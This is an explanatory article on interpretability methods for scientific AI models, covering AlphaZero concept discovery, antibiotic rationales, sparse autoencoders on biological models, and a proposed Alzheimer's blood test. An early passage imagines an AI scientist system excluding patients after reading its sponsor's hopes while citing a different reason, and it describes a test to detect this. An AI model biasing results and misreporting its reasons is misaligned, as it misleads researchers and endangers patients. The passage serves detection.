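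Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgment, before they see the system's recommendation and explanation. Reviewers could similarly write down what a sound model should rely on before they look at the maps. They would be less likely to invent a justification for whatever the maps highlight.

### Testing an explanation

A reviewer can treat an explanation as a prediction and ask the authors to test it. If a saliency map suggests that a network relied on a shadow in the lung, the authors can blot out the shadow and run the network again. If the score hardly changes, either the map was misleading or the network got the same information from elsewhere in the image, as it could with the two chemical groups.

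An editor could also use the hint test. Suppose an AI scientist system writes that it excluded 12 patients because their records were incomplete, but its logs show that it had first read an email in which the company said it hoped for a positive result. The editor could ask for 20 runs with the email and 20 without it. If the system excludes the patients in 18 of the runs with the email and only six of the others, the email almost certainly affected the decision, whatever reason appears in the chain of thought. If the numbers are about the same, the email probably made little difference. The reviewer would still need to look at the 12 records to decide whether the exclusion was justified.

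## What interpretability tools recover from scientific models

Self-reports and heat maps leave out most of what happens inside a network. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out how a model arrived at a result by studying its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. Anthropic's researchers did this when they traced how Claude added 36 and 59. Interpretability researchers have found testable ideas in scientific models, but they have been much less successful at fully explaining why a model produced a particular output.

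### Looking for new chess ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network estimates which moves look best and who is likely to win, and Monte Carlo tree search uses those estimates to explore promising sequences of moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

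They treated a concept as a direction in the activations. One layer of the network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. A concept is another list of the same length, v, and v · z (multiply the matching entries and add them up) measures how strongly the concept is present. To find v, the researchers took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search. They required the preferred sequence to score at least as high at every step t:

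v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻.

In a toy network with three activations, suppose the good sequence leads to (2, 1, 5) and the poor one to (2, 4, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) then gives 5 for the good sequence and 1 for the poor one. Many directions usually meet the conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (The conditions need a margin, because a list made up entirely of zeros would otherwise satisfy them.)

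The researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to favour ideas that the program had learned late in training. Many of the resulting directions still represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

One filter was teachability. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions that met its conditions. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they report, the earlier version learned faster from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate directions.

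The other filter was novelty. The researchers extracted the main patterns in the network's activations for AlphaZero's own games, and did the same for grandmasters' games. They tried to rebuild v from k patterns of each kind and calculated

novelty = error with k human patterns − error with k AlphaZero patterns.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

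"Novel" here means only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. An idea could therefore count as novel even if grandmasters know it well but seldom get the chance to play it.

### What the four grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They solved one set without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

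| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth grandmaster, which would be consistent with 7 correct answers out of 16. Together, the four grandmasters improved from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent.

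In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn push weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

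Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. Their own counts don't allow a figure that small, at least if each concept counts as one independent result. The most even pattern that fits the counts is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three ties and two losses of one. That gives a standard error of

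√(1.31 / 13) ≈ 0.32,

where 1.31 is the variance of the 13 changes. Luck alone would then produce an average change this large about 2 per cent of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster may simply have learned to look for slow, surprising moves rather than the intended concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think grandmasters are less prone to it. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then giving them the same final puzzles. They made this kind of comparison for the student network but not for the people. The study therefore shows that four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions, but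 not that the selected concepts caused the change or how much an ordinary player would gain.

No one fully put the concepts into words, either. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what two of their example puzzles have in common. A grandmaster who had learned the idea from those puzzles would struggle to pass Tao's test of giving a talk and taking questions. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

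Chess also has a check that most sciences lack, because AlphaZero plays well enough for its moves to serve as a good answer key. A network that predicts disease may contain a new idea about biology or a mistake, and only further experiments can show which.

### Substructures as reasons for an antibiotic

Wong, Zheng and colleagues ran such experiments in their antibiotic study. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, and trained graph networks like the one that identified halicin. They then used the networks to score 12,076,365 more compounds to find ones likely to stop the bacteria without harming human cells.

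They used Monte Carlo tree search to find reasons for the high scores. The search removes pieces from the edge of a molecule, runs the network on what is left, and looks for a small fragment that still scores high. They call this fragment a *rationale*. Suppose a molecule scores 0.80. It scores 0.78 without one side chain and 0.74 without a second, but 0.05 without its central ring. The rationale would then be the ring and whatever remains attached to it.

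Unlike methods that remove one chemical group at a time, this search can detect when either of two groups is enough for a high score. However, a bare fragment may not resemble any complete molecule in the training data, so the network's score for it may mean little.

The researchers grouped promising compounds by their rationales and treated each group as a possible class of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in these classes. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice. The bacteria developed little resistance to it.

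Wong said in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* that the team had "pretty strong evidence" of how the class works. The compounds appear to disrupt the energy supply across the bacterial membrane, much as halicin does. The team gave its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit, for further study of the compounds' chemistry and possible medical use.

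Laboratory tests confirmed that molecules containing certain fragments tend to stop the bacteria, but not that the networks had relied on those fragments. An inaccurate account of a network could still point to a good class of drugs. This uncertainty matters little to a chemist, because she now knows which part of the molecule to keep and which parts she can alter. She could not have learned that from halicin's place in a ranking.

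### How a sparse autoencoder works

Rationales explain one molecule at a time, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* is meant to list all the concepts that a layer of a network represents. Individual activations make a poor list because a layer can represent more concepts than it has activations (*superposition*), so one activation may respond to several unrelated concepts.

Researchers have applied the method to ESM-2, a protein model. Its developers trained it by hiding about 15 per cent of the amino acids in each protein and having the model predict them from the rest. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses a small version of ESM-2, which has 320 activations per amino acid in each layer, and expands those activations into 10,240 features.

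1. Researchers run many proteins through the model and record the 320 activations, x, at each amino acid.
2. An encoder turns x into the longer list of features, z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂). Training sets the numbers in W₁, b₁ and b₂, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, x̂ = W₂z + b₁.
4. Training reduces the error in x̂ while keeping most features at zero. A common version minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ, where a larger λ forces more features to zero.
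5. Researchers look at where each feature is active and give it a name. If one is active almost only where proteins bind zinc, they might call it "zinc binding".
6. They can then switch the feature off and see how the model's predictions change.

People or other software supply the features' names, since steps 1 to 4 don't refer to biology. *ProtSAE* (2025) describes an alternative that uses biological categories during training. This should make the features easier to name, but perhaps less likely to reveal something biologists have no category for.

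### Features in protein, genome and cell models

*PairSAE* (2026) lists several studies that apply these tools to protein models and one that applies them to Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that the InterPLM project found thousands of features in the protein model ESM-2 that correspond to binding sites, structural patterns and functional regions of proteins. Biologists already knew much of this, so the result mainly shows that the model had learned real biology.

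*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features linked to the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some features marked amino acids already known to stabilise the molecule, and others marked candidates that nobody had described. A laboratory could test the new candidates by making nanobodies with and without them and measuring the difference. The study also reports that interpreting each feature still depends heavily on manual work by experts.

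Experts can't describe every feature of a large model themselves. The ESMC study used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and GPT-5 agents described each one. They assigned 2,984 features to places where proteins bind other molecules and 1,189 to the chemistry of enzymes. A biologist who relies on these descriptions is trusting one opaque model's account of another. She also can't tell from a description whether the feature has a clear meaning or the agents merely gave it a plausible name.

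Two 2026 studies of models trained on gene activity in single cells were less encouraging. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), 29 to 59 per cent of features matched entries in databases of known biology. The features mostly reflected which genes are active together, with little sign of which genes control others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched features off and traced the effects through later layers. In comparisons with experiments that turn genes down, the predicted direction of change was right 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

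One explanation is that the tools worked but the models never learned causal relationships, so there were none to find. That would be useful for a biologist to know before spending money on a gene that a model had ranked highly. The other explanation is that the models did learn causal relationships and the tools missed them, which these studies can't fully rule out.

### A proposed blood test for Alzheimer's disease

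The most ambitious medical claim comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, which built a model called Pleiades. Prima Mente trained the model on human DNA and methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire investigated what the model's diagnosis was based on. *Probes*, simple models trained to read a known property from activations, showed that Pleiades represented both the tags and the length of each fragment, but they did not show whether the diagnosis used either. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and measured how strongly the diagnosis responded to each feature. Nine features, all of which tracked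 fragment length, accounted for most of the performance. This was surprising because earlier research had linked the disease to the tags.

Goodfire next tried to do without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across repeated samples of the data, combined them in a short formula, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

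| Basis of the simple formula | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methyl tags | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. An AUC of 0.78 would mean the formula scored the patient higher in about 122 of those pairs. That is better than chance, but the intervals overlap too much to tell from 25 people whether fragment length identifies patients better than the tags do.

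The biomarker is also less new than the title suggests. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exploratory study that found unusual fragment patterns in Alzheimer's patients, including a lower concentration of fragments about 166 units long. This gives Goodfire's idea some independent support. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports almost the same typical fragment length in 35 patients (167 units) and 35 healthy people (165). That study measured length across the whole sample, while Goodfire measured it in selected regions, so both results could be right.

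A difference in fragment length may also come from how or when blood was collected, rather than from the brain. Liu and colleagues warn that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can change fragment length. One study also found more short fragments in healthy people's blood half an hour after a meal. If a clinic took patients' blood after breakfast and healthy volunteers' blood before it, a model could learn that difference and appear to detect Alzheimer's. Goodfire acknowledges that its tools cannot distinguish signs of disease from effects of data collection.

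No outside group seems to have tested the formula yet, and Goodfire lists Prima Mente as a customer. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89 per cent success. That figure measures the model's accuracy but does not show whether fragment length explains it.

Still, Goodfire sensibly used the autoencoder to choose an idea and then tested that idea on new people with a formula anyone can read. Another laboratory can repeat the test without Pleiades, and the result won't depend on whether the autoencoder described the model correctly.

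### Features that look meaningful by chance

In most studies, researchers can't check an autoencoder's features against the concepts the network uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data made from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

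An autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong features. Suppose two true features, A and B, nearly always occur together and with equal strength. An autoencoder that learns the combined feature A + B rebuilds those activations just as well with one active feature instead of two, so the rule that keeps most features at zero favours the wrong answer. A biologist who named the combined feature after A would miss that B was involved.

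Korznikov and colleagues also made autoencoders with the features' directions, or the pattern of when features were active, fixed at random values. On activations from real networks, these scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features looked, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When the researchers changed features to alter the model's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. This resembles the finding that untrained networks can produce sensible saliency maps. Scores like these are weak evidence of whether training has found anything real.

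Biologists can check features against databases as well as their own impressions, but some database matches will also occur by chance. If researchers compare 10,240 features with 500 biological labels, they make about 5.1 million comparisons. A cut-off that admits one chance match per 1,000 comparisons would let through about 5,100 false matches. A stricter cut-off solves most of this problem, as long as the researchers count every comparison they made.

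Features may also fail to reappear when researchers repeat the training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting point. For one large autoencoder, different runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A feature that appears in one run but not another could still be useful, but it is hard to call it the model's own concept.

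The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in messages to a language model. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Probes need labelled examples of the thing to be detected, so they can't replace sparse autoencoders when researchers hope to find something unknown.

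A pattern inside a model may reliably match a known scientific feature without explaining the model's predictions. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models that interpret genetic variants, describes *attention weights*, which control how much one part of a protein influences the model's treatment of another. In one study, up to 63 per cent of the strongest weights connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 per cent expected by chance. According to the review, this does not prove that the model uses the protein's structure to make its predictions. To test this, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its predictions change.

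### What journals and committees could ask for

A journal can already ask for several checks when a paper claims to have found a model's reasons:

- The same analysis on a random baseline, with both scores in the paper. Korznikov and colleagues offer theirs for reuse.
- A second autoencoder trained from a different starting point, and a list of the features that appear in both.
- The effect of switching off the named feature, next to the effect of switching off others that are equally active.
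- A test of the resulting idea on new data, with a readable formula where one will do.

For a blood test like Goodfire's, Liu and colleagues also want researchers to report the type of tube, the processing time and how they spun the samples, and to avoid splitting one person's samples between the training and test data. Researchers would probably catch more mistakes with these ordinary laboratory precautions than with a better autoencoder.

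Outsiders can repeat interpretability checks on a model only if they have its parameters. Academics can get AlphaFold 3's parameters on request. If a company offers a model only through a website, reviewers can see its answers but not its activations, so a journal that publishes claims about the model's inner workings has to trust the company.

An ethics committee will more often need to know what a finding means for participants. Suppose a study plans to give participants their results from a fragment-length test that correctly classifies 70 per cent of patients and 70 per cent of healthy people, which is about what an AUC of 0.78 allows. In a group where half the people have Alzheimer's, 70 per cent of positive results would be right. Among 1,000 older people of whom 50 have the disease, the test would flag 35 patients and 285 healthy people, so only about 11 per cent of positive results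 would be right. The committee could reasonably forbid the researchers to return results at this stage, even if the explanation sounds convincing.

No current tool can give a committee a complete list of what a large model relied on, or show that it did not rely on something. If researchers find a feature that tracks patients' income and show that switching it off changes who gets into a trial, the committee has good evidence of a problem. The committee learns little from a search that finds no such feature, because in the artificial data, a search for one particular true feature with most of the leading autoencoders would have missed it more than nine times in ten. The committee would still need the model's error rates for richer and poorer patients, which researchers can measure without examining the model's internals.
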